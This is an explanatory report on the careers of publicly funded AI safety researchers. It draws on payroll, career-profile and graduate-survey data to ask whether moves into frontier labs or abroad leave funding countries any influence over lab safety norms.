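# Where Publicly Funded AI Safety Researchers Go, and What Influence Their Funders Keep

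## Who counts, where they go, and what influence would mean

AI safety research covers making AI systems reliable, testing them for dangerous behaviour, understanding how they work inside and governing their use. Many of the people who do this work trained in doctoral programmes and postdoctoral posts that a government at least partly funded. Some stay in universities, while others join public bodies, startups or frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Of these labs, OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. A country such as Britain or Canada can therefore pay to train an expert who later works for a company over which it has little power.

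Finding out whether the country that funded the researchers still has some influence over safety norms in the labs requires both counting people and establishing cause and effect. Safety norms are the shared expectations, written or not, about what developers test, disclose, delay or refuse to build. Even the counting is difficult, because "publicly funded", "safety" and "left the country" each have more than one reasonable meaning.

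### How public money reaches a researcher

In Britain the main channel is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency. Doctoral students cannot apply to it themselves. According to UKRI's *Studentships and doctoral training*, the agency awards training grants to universities, which recruit the students and support them from the grant. With a research grant, a professor wins money for a project and hires a doctoral student or a postdoc (a researcher on a temporary contract after the doctorate) to help with it. A personal fellowship goes straight to the researcher, as UKRI notes in *How we fund research and innovation skills development*.

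A study that traces researchers from lists of fellows will miss most postdocs on public money, because UKRI supports the equivalent of about 16,000 full-time postdocs a year through its grants but had only 1,955 active fellows in 2024–25. UKRI supported 17% of the people who began a doctorate in the UK that year (5,115 of 29,445), down from 21% nine years earlier.

American doctoral students more often live on an assistantship, a part-time research or teaching job at their own university. Of the 2,217 people who took US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024 and reported their main source of support, 57.7% named research assistantships or traineeships, 15.9% teaching assistantships and 14.9% fellowships or similar awards, according to *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, a National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics table from a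 federal survey. These categories don't identify who paid, since a research assistantship can be funded by a federal grant, a company's gift or the university's own budget.

*Computer and information sciences master's and doctoral student demographics*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, reports how enrolled students are funded. In 2023 the field had 19,116 full-time doctoral students, of whom 4,532 (24%) depended mainly on federal money and 11,349 (59%) mainly on their university. But state universities get part of their budgets from state governments, so the share of students with mainly public support is probably higher than 24%, though these figures don't show by how much.

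A researcher's nationality doesn't show who paid for their training, either. Of the 2,217 new doctorate recipients in 2024, 1,319 held temporary visas, and they relied on research assistantships more than citizens and permanent residents did (64% against 49%). The funding country is therefore the one whose government paid for the training.

Often there are several payers. New American doctorates may report more than one source of support, which is why the shares in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients' sources of financial support* add up to more than 100%. Britain's Centres for Doctoral Training (CDTs), which train students in yearly cohorts on a single theme, mix the money by design. UKRI's *EPSRC Centres for Doctoral Training exercise 2023* lists the contributions to 65 centres, most of them in fields far from AI:

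- £479 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a part of UKRI
- about £7 million from UKRI's biology council
- £16 million from the Ministry of Defence
- £169 million from universities
- £420 million, in cash and in kind, from business, public-sector and charity partners

The research councils and the ministry put in about 46% of the total. The public share is larger than that, because some partners are public bodies and universities are also partly publicly funded.

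Funding for AI safety research can combine public money with money from the AI labs themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, leads a research fund called the Alignment Project. In February 2026 the fund totalled £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, several charities and public bodies in Canada and Australia also back it, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. A postdoc on one of those projects could be paid by more than one government and by a company that later hires her.

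A publicly funded researcher is someone whose doctorate or postdoctoral post was wholly or partly funded by a government body, directly or through a university grant. This broad definition covers both a student whose whole stipend came from the state and one for whom the state paid a tenth, though any claim that the public "lost" the second student is weaker. The definition also does not settle whether the person would have trained anyway with other funding.

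### What counts as safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field. They argue for including all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would bring in work on bias, misinformation and privacy. But they observe that many safety researchers reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. They add that the definition affects whom the public and politicians treat as experts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, also favours a broad definition, on the grounds that published safety research covers many risks throughout a system's life, not mainly human extinction.

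The choice greatly affects any count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. It counted only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva chose this narrow definition of safety because it matches the risks on which the companies' own safety frameworks require action, though the paper criticises the field for defining safety in a way that leaves out racial harm. Of the papers sorted, 2,182 qualified, or about 3%.

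Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had already sorted papers from many of the same conferences under a broader definition of safety that includes robustness and verification. Silva matched the two datasets and found 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Under the narrow definition, only 27.3% of these were classed as safety, while 31.0% fell into a separate class for reliability and explanation, 32.1% into general machine learning and the rest into ethics. A researcher who proves that small changes to a picture cannot fool an image classifier counts as a safety expert only under the broad definition.

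Even with the definition fixed, a count of people depends on how much safety work makes someone a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller counted 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, of whom 1,233 had at least two papers in the dataset. Many of the others may be students who helped with one paper and moved on. A funding agency that wants to show results has a reason to prefer the larger number, while the smaller one suits critics who think the labs are hiring away scarce researchers.

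### The four parts of a destination

A graduate's destination has four parts: the sector (university, government, company or charity), the country where the person works, the country where the employer has its headquarters, and whether the job concerns safety. People tend to conflate the two countries, which is a serious mistake in Britain because a graduate can now join an American lab without moving abroad. Constantin (2026) reported in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that Anthropic and OpenAI have been racing to expand in London and taking record amounts of office space.

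Here is an invented example. Suppose that 100 people finish publicly funded British doctorates in machine learning in the same year, and that a year later they work in these places:

| Where they work (invented figures) | Graduates | Of these, in safety jobs |
|---|---|---|
| British universities | 30 | 6 |
| British government | 5 | 4 |
| British companies, in Britain | 20 | 3 |
| London offices of US companies | 25 | 8 |
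| US offices of US companies | 12 | 5 |
| Universities abroad | 8 | 2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **28** |

Britain has lost 20 of the people it funded if we count by country of work, and 45 if we count by where their employer has its headquarters. The second figure includes 25 people in the London offices of US companies, who still live and pay tax in Britain. If every move into a company counts as a loss to public research, the figure is 57, including the 20 people at British companies. If the money was meant to produce safety researchers, the loss is 72, including 24 people who never left British universities.

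Of the 28 people in safety jobs, a quarter work abroad, but just over half have a foreign employer. If a narrow definition of safety reduced this group by the same proportion as it reduced the conference papers (there is no particular reason to expect this), about eight people would remain, too few for percentages to mean much.

Some employers are hard to classify. Google DeepMind is British if classified by its head office and American if classified by its parent company. "Host country" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the country where a lab has its headquarters or one where it has a major research office.

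### Stock and flow

The 100 graduates are a flow, meaning the people who finish in one year. A stock is everyone in a given position on a given date, such as all the safety researchers a lab now employs. The two can change quite differently. UKRI's figures show that between 2015–16 and 2024–25 the number of students starting EPSRC-supported doctorates fell by 38%, from 3,210 to 1,992, while the number of active students fell by only 9%, from 11,999 to 10,895. New starts had risen to a peak by 2015–16, but the number of active students, which includes several years' intakes, did not yet fully reflect that rise. It has since been slow to reflect the fall in new starts.

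A flow is the natural measure of whether a country keeps its graduates, preferably one that follows the same people for some years. The usual statistic is the stay rate, the share of graduates still in the country of their degree after a stated number of years. A survey of first jobs alone can't show that someone left at 28 and came back at 35. The stock is a better measure of influence over a lab, because a lab's habits depend on everyone who works there, including people who trained long ago and in other countries.

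Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. If the number of researchers grew at anything like that rate, most of today's safety researchers entered the field within the past few years, and career records from the 2010s cover only a small share of them.

### Four routes of influence, and three views to test

A funding country might keep influence over a lab because its former students carry norms into the lab, because experts stay or return to work at home, because its grants come with conditions, or because it has legal power over the lab. Each of these could be true or false regardless of the others.

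The idea that people carry norms with them depends on several steps. Training has to give a researcher some conviction, say about testing a model before release, that she would not have picked up elsewhere. She has to keep that conviction despite the lab's pay, deadlines and colleagues. She then needs enough standing to act on it, and the lab has to do something it would not otherwise have done. A head count of alumni in labs doesn't show whether any of this happened. Even if it did, the norm may not be the funding country's in any useful sense, because doctoral students learn their norms from an international field at least as much as from the country that pays them.

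Experts who stay or return could have more direct influence by helping a government check what labs tell it. A body like AISI needs staff who understand frontier models well enough to test them, and many such people could also work for the labs. The staff's influence depends on whether the labs let them see anything important.

Grant conditions can cover what a student learns or what a graduate does next. UKRI requires its CDTs to teach responsible research and innovation. Some funders impose service obligations, under which graduates must either work for the government or in the country for a set time, or repay the money. But a training grant goes to a university, and terms that apply to the university do not obviously bind a graduate who has joined a company.

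A government's legal power over a lab depends on where the lab has its headquarters, offices or customers, regardless of who trained its staff. Two episodes in 2026 showed the limits of Britain's position. In June, White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of a British exemption from US restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its access to frontier models before release, following a White House hold (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Both episodes concerned access to models, which is less than influence over how a lab treats safety. But they suggest that the government of a lab's home country can decide a good deal that another country could not change by training the lab's staff.

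Three views are worth testing. The first is that moves to labs are a public loss, because taxpayers pay for the training, a company gets the benefit, and universities lose future teachers. In 2013, for example, two of Geoffrey Hinton's students at the University of Toronto went with him to Google, though Hinton himself divided his time between the company and the university. The second is that such moves put safety expertise where people decide what to test and when to release models, so a graduate may do more for the public inside a lab than outside it. The third is that training matters much less than law and location, so a country that wants a say over the labs should focus on where they operate and which rules they must obey before it considers who taught their staff.

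## Payroll and career records: moves into industry and what follows

Economists were studying the movement of AI researchers into companies before today's frontier labs became large employers. Roman Jurowetzki and co-authors reported in 2021 that researchers who moved to industry gained citations only temporarily, and in 2025 that they did less novel work afterwards. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that the loss of AI professors to technology firms led students to found fewer startups. This gives some support to the view that moves to labs are a public loss, since it suggests that the loss includes teaching as well as research. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) and *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) now build on this work with larger studies.

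Much of the earlier literature tracked researchers through their publications, but those who join companies publish much less and so fade from the publication record soon after they move. Payroll records still cover them, because employers report wages whether or not an employee publishes.

### Matching papers to payrolls

Akcigit and colleagues linked authors in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of academic papers, to employment records at the US Census Bureau. The records come from reports that employers file for state unemployment insurance. They cover over 95% of US private-sector employment and list each person's employer and pay by quarter.

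A name and a university are rarely enough to identify someone, so the team matched each author in three steps. It first searched for people with the author's name who lived within 50 miles of the institution on the paper, which often produced several candidates. It then found the institution in the Census Bureau's register of businesses. Finally, it looked for a candidate who had worked at that institution within two years of the paper's publication. If three people called Wei Zhang lived near Pittsburgh, but only one was on Carnegie Mellon University's payroll in the right years, the team would take her to be the author.

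The method matched 63% of author–paper pairs, a rate that hardly changed over the two decades. It misses people who live far from their institution and some students whose stipends don't count as wages. It also misses work outside the United States, so a researcher who leaves for London drops out of the data.

The resulting set contains 42,000 people who published most often in AI or one of six related fields, including machine learning, computer vision, data science and mathematical optimization. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% by 2019.

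Universities also gained AI researchers during that rise. The number in academia roughly tripled, from about 3,800 at the start of the period to about 12,000 around 2020. The number in industry grew faster, from about 3,500 to 22,500, so academia's share of the total fell.

People enter the data with their first paper and can stay in it after they stop publishing, so the 68% includes some who no longer do research. This probably helps explain why the industry share of AI papers rose from 27% to 32%, far less than the industry share of people.

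### What "industry" includes

In this study, academia means employers under two codes in the official American classification, one for colleges, universities and professional schools and the other for business schools and computer and management training. "Industry" means every other employer, including Google, hospitals, state agencies and charities that study AI risk. Researchers over 45 who left academia tended to go into health care, and some of them may only have moved from a university's payroll to that of its teaching hospital.

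The definition creates a problem for government jobs. A professor who leaves a university to test AI models at a public body counts as having moved to industry if the records include that body, and disappears from the data if they don't. Either way, the results don't show whether government gained anyone. Federal jobs are the most doubtful inclusion, because the underlying records come from state insurance systems and Akcigit and colleagues describe their coverage only for the private sector.

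Removing government jobs from the "industry" category would probably change the 68% figure only slightly. In 2024, only about 2% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into government, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly collection of AI statistics. If the share among all AI researchers is similar, the correction would lower the 68% by a few percentage points at most. But the error is serious for the question of public influence, because it counts publicly funded researchers who join a government safety institute as lost to the state when they have gone to work for it.

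### Pay, and who leaves

The gap between sectors in pay at the top of the field has grown much faster than the gap in their shares of researchers. The table shows annual earnings in 2015 dollars, from Akcigit and colleagues. The top 1% figure is roughly what someone earns if they are paid more than 99% of AI researchers in the same sector, and the top 10% figure is the equivalent for someone paid more than 90%.

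| AI researchers' annual earnings | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Academia, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Academia, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 |

The gap at the top 1% mark grew roughly fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by 75%. At the top 10% mark, academic pay in AI barely changed in twenty years.

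These figures probably understate what the best-paid people in industry receive, because they leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains. In academia, average real pay for AI researchers fell by 22%, but professors' pay didn't necessarily fall by that much. The field's growth brought in many doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn less and pull the average down.

As pay rose, the share of academic AI researchers moving to industry each year grew from about 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by the early 2020s. Nearly all of the movement is among younger researchers. In 2021 the rate was 6.6% for people under 40 and 1.1% for those aged 40 or more. Some of the younger group's moves must be by students taking a first job after finishing a doctorate, since many doctoral students are on a university's payroll.

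About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. By the study's sector definitions, the others had either returned to a university or dropped out of the US records. Returning may therefore be fairly common, which matters if a funding country hopes to get people back with experience of how companies work.

The destinations changed after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The yearly rate at which academics under 40 moved to large, old firms (at least 1,000 employees and 20 years old) rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues think large firms attracted more of them because they had the data and computing power that transformers need. This is plausible, but Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the jump may come from one very large employer reaching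 the age cutoff.

Some academics take industry money without leaving their universities. The share with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the true share is higher because the records omit most consulting. A professor who spends a day a week at an industry lab still counts as an academic.

### Research output after a move

To estimate how moving to industry affects a researcher's output, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left academia for industry with people who moved between academic jobs. This is better than a comparison with people who stayed put, since both groups were willing to change jobs. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018. The analysis compares people of similar age in the same field and year, and follows each of them for several years before and after the move.

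Three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group, and their chance of publishing anything in a given year was 30 percentage points lower. Their patents rose by 530% a year. Their earnings rose 63% more than those of people who moved within academia.

The relative increase in patents looks large because these researchers had so few before moving, when they averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. Applying the estimated changes to those averages gives about 0.74 papers and 0.38 patents a year, or about 1.35 fewer papers and 0.32 more patents per mover. The patent estimate is also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about two to eighteen times as many patents, while the interval for papers is a fall of 57% to 71%.

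It is unclear how much of this the move itself caused. The two groups' output followed similar trends beforehand, which makes a causal effect more plausible. But someone who has lost interest in writing papers may choose a company for that reason, and comparing earlier trends can't rule this out. The sample includes only people who stayed outside academia for at least four years, so the estimate doesn't apply to short visits.

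On this evidence, researchers who move into industry publish much less. University researchers and government testers rely partly on published work to find out how AI systems behave, so they can learn less from a researcher who has moved. To that extent, the public-loss view has good support. But researchers can publish less without doing less research, and a fall in papers doesn't show whether they have any influence over how their employer treats safety.

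### Career profiles and a conference's decisions

Miserocchi and colleagues collected papers from 89 computer science conferences and matched the authors to the job histories that people post on a professional networking site. They kept about 150,000 of almost 900,000 authors, each with a clear match, a degree and at least one job. About 45% had lived or worked in the United States, so the study covers more than American payrolls. Its weakness is that it depends on what people choose to post.

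Among those with doctorates, the share working in academia three years after graduation fell from 61% for the class of 2005 to 47% for the class of 2020. The share on the tenure track, meaning in or on the way to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%. The share at six "top firms" (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%, so most of the 14-point shift into industry went to other companies. Graduates of the 50 best computer science departments shifted toward industry at least as sharply as other graduates, which is evidence against the idea that companies mainly hire people universities don't want.

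Researchers who had written AI papers were especially likely to join the six firms. This could be because the firms look for such papers, or because people who want to work at Google choose to write them. To separate the two explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues used records from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes every submission with its referees' scores and the final decision.

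Three or four referees score each paper from 1 to 10. The conference accepts most papers with an average above 6.5 and rejects most of those below 5. For papers in between, a lot depends on which editor handles them. In a 2014 experiment at another large AI conference, a second editor and set of referees considered papers that the conference had accepted and turned down 60% of them.

The study started with about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. It excluded those already at one of the six firms and gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones. After this weighting, the two groups had the same average age, education, publication record and job history, and their papers had similar scores. The study then tested whether accepted authors became more likely to join the six firms.

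Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the firms by 2.9 percentage points a year after the conference, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. For students and postdocs, the increase reached 9.4 points by the third year and was concentrated among men. Acceptance made women in this group more likely to get tenure-track jobs.

This comparison assumes that, apart from the decision itself, accepted and rejected authors with the same measured characteristics would have had similar careers. The assumption fails if editors respond to something that employers also value and that the data don't capture, such as an unusually original idea in a paper with middling scores. This may have happened, since accepted papers still averaged 0.38 points more after the weighting equalised each paper's most common score and its lowest score. But several ways of weighting and matching gave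 similar results, and accepted authors were no more likely than rejected ones to list a full-time job, so they weren't simply keeping their profiles more up to date. The direction of the effect seems credible, though its exact size is less certain.

This is awkward for public funders, whose money most often supports students and postdocs. Funders hope these researchers will write good conference papers, but the same papers help companies find them. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, and many hold recruiting events there.

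### The missing papers

Miserocchi and colleagues also compared the output of people who joined the six firms with that of people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, those at the firms published about 57% fewer papers a year relative to the other group. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers.

From this they estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record because researchers chose top firms over academic jobs, along with 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science. They caution that the estimate is too high if people write more than usual just before a move in order to attract an offer, and too low if those who joined the firms would otherwise have kept increasing their output faster than their peers.

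The calculation is also doubtful because it compares each person at a firm with someone who got a tenure-track job, and the number of those jobs is limited. If a strong researcher turns down a professorship, the university usually hires someone else, who also writes papers. The loss to public research would then be the difference between the two people's output, plus whatever is lost if the post stays empty. This could be much less than 1,050 papers a year.

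The missing papers also differ systematically from those still published. After joining the six firms, researchers became relatively more likely to produce AI papers in the top tenth by citations, though they became less likely to publish anything that others cited. Their highly cited work outside AI declined. Robotics, security, databases and human–computer interaction had some of the largest falls. Miserocchi and colleagues argue that the loss in robotics and security reduces independent checking of systems that hospitals and factories use, but they counted the papers in these areas and did not measure how many tested anything for safety.

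If 3% of the 1,050 lost papers would have been about AI safety, the share Silva found under a narrow definition of safety, the loss would be roughly 30 safety papers a year. This is only a guide to scale, because safety researchers may move, and publish after moving, at quite different rates from other researchers.

The two studies differ on how much researchers had published before moving to industry. In the payroll data, people who left for industry had published less than those who moved between universities (2.09 papers a year against 3.39). In the profile data, people who joined the six firms had published more than those who took tenure-track jobs, especially in AI. Both findings can be right because "industry" in the payroll data includes every kind of employer, while the six firms can choose from among the best researchers.

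### New doctorates since 2022

More recent figures seem to show the opposite trend. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that all of the growth went to academia. It says this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

The underlying numbers are small enough to set out in full. They cover only people who went to one of three kinds of employer.

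| First job of new AI doctorates | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 278 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 103 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| **Total** | **362** | **388** | **442** |

Of the 80 additional people, 66 went into academia, so "all of the growth" is a slight exaggeration. The number going into industry hardly changed, so as the total grew, industry's share fell from 77% to 65%, still about two in three. The number going into government tripled, but only to nine people in two countries.

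The figures come from earlier rounds of the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which asks university computing departments each year about their students and staff. Responses fell from 182 departments in 2022 to 157 in 2024, half of those invited. The association warns that changes in who responds can produce a trend where none exists. A shrinking sample can't easily explain a rising total, so the growth in doctorates is probably real. The split between academia and industry is less reliable, since a few large departments could shift it.

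The Computing Research Association tracked doctorates in all of computing at a fixed group of American departments that answered every year. Industry's share of graduates with known jobs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, which suggests that the move towards academia was not just a result of which departments responded. But in 2025 industry's share rose to 61.4%, and academia's fell from 40.1% to 33.1%.

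So the turn towards academia may already be over. It's hard to be sure for AI, because the new edition lists graduates' specialties separately from their employers. Even for computing as a whole, departments didn't know what kind of employer more than a quarter of new US doctoral graduates (578 of 2,093) had gone to in 2025.

### Why these findings are compatible

The sources answer different questions about overlapping groups of people:

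| Source | Who is counted | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akcigit and colleagues | Everyone in US jobs who publishes mainly on AI | 2001 to 2019 | Industry share up from 48% to 68% |
| Miserocchi and colleagues | Computing researchers worldwide, three years after a doctorate | Classes of 2005 to 2020 | Academic share down from 61% to 47% |
| Stanford HAI | New AI doctorates in the US and Canada, first job | 2022 to 2024 | Academic share up from 22% to 33% |
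| Computing Research Association | New US computing doctorates, first job | 2022 to 2025 | Industry share down from 63% to 55%, then up to 61% |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the findings cover different periods. Academia's share went through a long decline before 2022, and the short rise in new academic jobs since then doesn't disprove it.

The rest arises because one year's new AI doctorates are few compared with all the AI researchers now working. The payroll data cover roughly 34,000 people around 2020, about 68% of them in industry. Adding the 442 graduates of 2024, 65% of whom went to industry, would lower the overall industry share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The two populations don't match exactly, but that doesn't change the conclusion. Academia would have to attract far more than a third of new graduates, for many years, before the balance of the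 whole field changed much.

A first job in academia is also often temporary. Many new PhDs who stay take a postdoc for a few years, and young academics keep leaving. If the 145 people who went into academia in 2024 left for industry at 6.6% a year, the rate for academics under 40 in 2021, and nobody came back, about 42 of them would be in industry after five years, though a survey of first jobs would still count all 145 as academic.

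None of these figures shows why more graduates stayed. They may have preferred university work, or companies may have offered fewer jobs. A funder would want to know which, because the increase is likely to last after companies start hiring again only if graduates prefer university work.

### Records of who was paid from a grant

Neither payrolls nor online profiles record who paid for anyone's training. The American data that come closest are UMETRICS (Universities: Measuring the Impacts of Research on Innovation, Competitiveness and Science). Universities supply their accounts, which show the individual payments from each research grant. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data Linking Research Spending, Employment, and Businesses* describes a release that covers grants at 19 universities between 2001 and 2016, along with the employees and businesses those grants paid.

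Grant payroll records have a clear advantage over lists of authors because they include people who are never named on a paper. A technician or student may work on a federal grant for years and acquire valuable skills, yet be missing from every study based on publications.

A pilot project called Industries of Ideas is applying the method to AI in Ohio. Jason Owen-Smith of the University of Michigan describes it in *New Approaches to Characterize Industries*, a collection edited by Orrell (2025). The project began with 94,235 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences since 2010, then used a statistical model of co-authorship records to identify another 154,096 likely AI researchers. About 39% of the combined group of roughly 248,000 had listed an American institution on a paper.

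The project next finds the grants that these researchers held and uses UMETRICS to identify everyone the grants paid. It then looks for the same people in Ohio's unemployment insurance records, which show who employs them after they leave the university. Owen-Smith reasons that if AI is what AI researchers do, then the AI industry consists of the firms that hire them, however those firms are officially classified.

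This would link a public grant to a later employer, which none of the studies above can do. But the pilot was still building its data system when Real World Data Science's *Meeting the unprecedented challenges AI poses in the labour market* (2024) described it. The wage records also come from a single state, so someone who trains on a federal grant in Ohio and then joins a lab in San Francisco drops out of the data. The design suits a state that wants to know whether research grants bring local jobs, but following people into frontier labs would require records from many more states, especially California.

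A quicker way may be to combine the UMETRICS release with the employment records that Akcigit and colleagues used, since approved researchers can access both through the same network of secure federal data centres. In principle, someone could then check whether AI researchers paid from federal grants moved to industry more or less often than others. The results would cover only some universities and stop well before the present. They would also leave out students whom a state university supported from its own budget, although these students count as publicly funded in the broad sense. Even so, none of the sources discussed here contains such a direct comparison.

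### Frontier labs and safety work

The payroll data end in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded, and the analysis of what happens after a move covers only moves made by 2018. The career profiles run to 2023. Safety research has grown so fast since 2020 that neither study provides much evidence about most of the people who now do it.

The six "top firms" also exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, though they include Google DeepMind through Alphabet. A student who joins Anthropic therefore counts as joining an ordinary company, and a researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI counts as leaving the top firms. Miserocchi and colleagues say they plan to use a definition that changes over time. In the payroll data, OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to belong to the group of large, old firms that drew more young academics after 2017. Confidentiality rules also prevent users of the Census Bureau's data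 from publishing figures for very small groups, which could rule out separate results for safety researchers even if the data identified them.

Neither study's data identifies safety researchers. The payroll study sorts papers into seven fields, none of which is safety. The profile study sorts them by conference, and the closest of its four broad areas groups computer security with visualization and computational biology. We also shouldn't assume that safety researchers publish less after a move, as others do. A company might keep their findings secret, or might want the credit for publishing them. If it published them on its own website instead of at a conference, the profile study would still record a fall in output.

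A student who finished a federally funded doctorate in 2024 and went to Anthropic to test models for dangerous behaviour would be too recent for both of the large studies. She could be one of the 288 people in the survey of new doctorates who went into industry that year, but nothing there would show who had paid for her training or what she now works on.

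## Graduate surveys: leaving the country that paid

A researcher who takes a job abroad usually drops out of the payroll records of the country that trained her, so governments mostly rely on surveys to find out who has left. Britain surveys its graduates about fifteen months after they finish. The United States surveys a sample of people with American doctorates every two years. Other studies infer moves from the addresses on research papers or from online career profiles. Very little of this work separates AI from other fields, and the surveys discussed here give no figure for people who work on AI safety.

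### British doctorates after fifteen months

Vitae's *What do researchers do?* (2026) uses the official Graduate Outcomes survey to describe people who completed UK doctorates in 2022–23. Vitae is the researcher-careers arm of a charity, the Careers Research and Advisory Centre (CRAC). The survey had answers from 10,690 of them, about 45%. Of those who answered, 91% were working, and 41% of those with UK jobs worked in higher education.

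Only 6% of the UK graduates were working overseas, while about 60% of the international graduates were working in the UK. Both figures matter because public money also trains foreign students. Suppose, hypothetically, that 70 of 100 funded students are British and 30 are international. About four of the British students would then be abroad, as would up to twelve of the international students (fewer if some stayed in Britain without a job). Most of the people Britain trained and lost could therefore be foreign students, whom the 6% figure excludes.

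PhD graduates who leave the UK often seem to do so to stay in academia. According to Times Higher Education's *More UK PhD graduates looking overseas for jobs, study finds* (2026), 44% of those working abroad had university research jobs, compared with 22% of those working in the UK. Robin Mellors-Bourne of CRAC, the lead author of the Vitae analysis, said that many more UK graduates had gone overseas for research posts than in earlier years. The share of all graduates in university research fell from 27% to 22% between the 2022 and 2026 editions, while the share doing research outside universities rose from 10% to 14%. The typical leaver may therefore be a postdoc who still publishes, rather than someone joining a company abroad.

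Vitae's headline figures combine all subjects, and the only detail about computer science in the press report concerns pay. About 3% of graduates earned more than £100,000. Mellors-Bourne said they were generally young engineers and computer scientists at firms like JP Morgan, or older bioscience graduates who were probably hospital consultants.

### The people who didn't answer

More than half of the graduates didn't respond, and those who had moved abroad were probably harder to reach. In *Scoping revisions to the Graduate Outcomes survey*, a report for UKRI, Hancock and Wakeling (2025) warn that graduates who move abroad or change their contact details may be difficult or impossible to find for a follow-up survey. The same problem could affect the first survey, since a graduate who has moved to California may no longer read her university email.

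If the 45% response rate applied to UK graduates, and nonrespondents were twice as likely to be abroad as respondents, the true share abroad would be about 9.3% rather than 6%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 12.6%. The real error may be smaller, because UK graduates probably responded at a higher rate than international ones, and because people in informal work, many of whom may be in Britain, are less likely to answer employment surveys. Even if 12.6% were abroad, a large majority of UK graduates would still be at home.

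An older survey with a much higher response rate, close to 80% of UK graduates, gives similar results. *International mobility after the PhD* (Dias Lopes and Hancock, 2024) used it to study 28,535 British doctoral graduates who finished between 2012–13 and 2016–17 and had jobs six months later. Of these, 7.8% were working abroad. About 40% of those abroad were in other European countries and a third were in North America.

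The difference between the earlier figure of 7.8% and the later 6% may not reflect a fall in emigration, because the later survey asked people nine months further on after graduation and far fewer of them answered. The two sources also disagree about the trend. Dias Lopes and Hancock found that the most recent entrants in their data were less likely to go abroad, perhaps because of Brexit, whereas Mellors-Bourne reports a rise since the last edition of his analysis.

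### Whether public money made a difference

The older survey is unusually useful because it recorded who paid each student's fees. Dias Lopes and Hancock compared graduates who had paid their own fees with those who had been funded, adjusting for field, university, age and other characteristics. They found that graduates funded by the research councils or the British Academy were 1.1 percentage points more likely to go abroad than those who had paid for themselves, while those funded by the government or an employer were 3.1 points less likely.

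Neither result shows that funding changed anyone's decision. Research councils choose students with strong records, who would probably get more foreign offers anyway, and someone whose employer pays for a doctorate often has a job to return to. The study also tested many associations without correcting for the number of tests, so the 1.1 points could be partly chance. The study does suggest that a research council grant, by itself, does little to keep people in Britain.

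Field and university mattered somewhat more. Graduates in physical science, technology, engineering and mathematics were 1.7 to 3.7 points more likely to leave than those in other fields, and graduates of Oxford and Cambridge were 4.8 points more likely to leave than those from the newest universities. Machine learning researchers from Oxford or Cambridge, whom frontier labs are keen to hire, would therefore probably leave at an above-average rate.

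### Foreign students in the United States

American statistics measure how many foreign students stay rather than how many leave. The latest figures come from *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), a table from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation. It gives the share of science and engineering (S&E) doctoral graduates on temporary visas who were living in the United States in February 2023, about five or ten years after their degrees. The table groups computer science with mathematics.

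The previous round, *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024), looked at where people lived in 2021.

| Computer and mathematical sciences | Still in the US after about 5 years | Still in the US after about 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Living there in 2021 | 79% (classes of 2015–17) | 63% (classes of 2010–12) |
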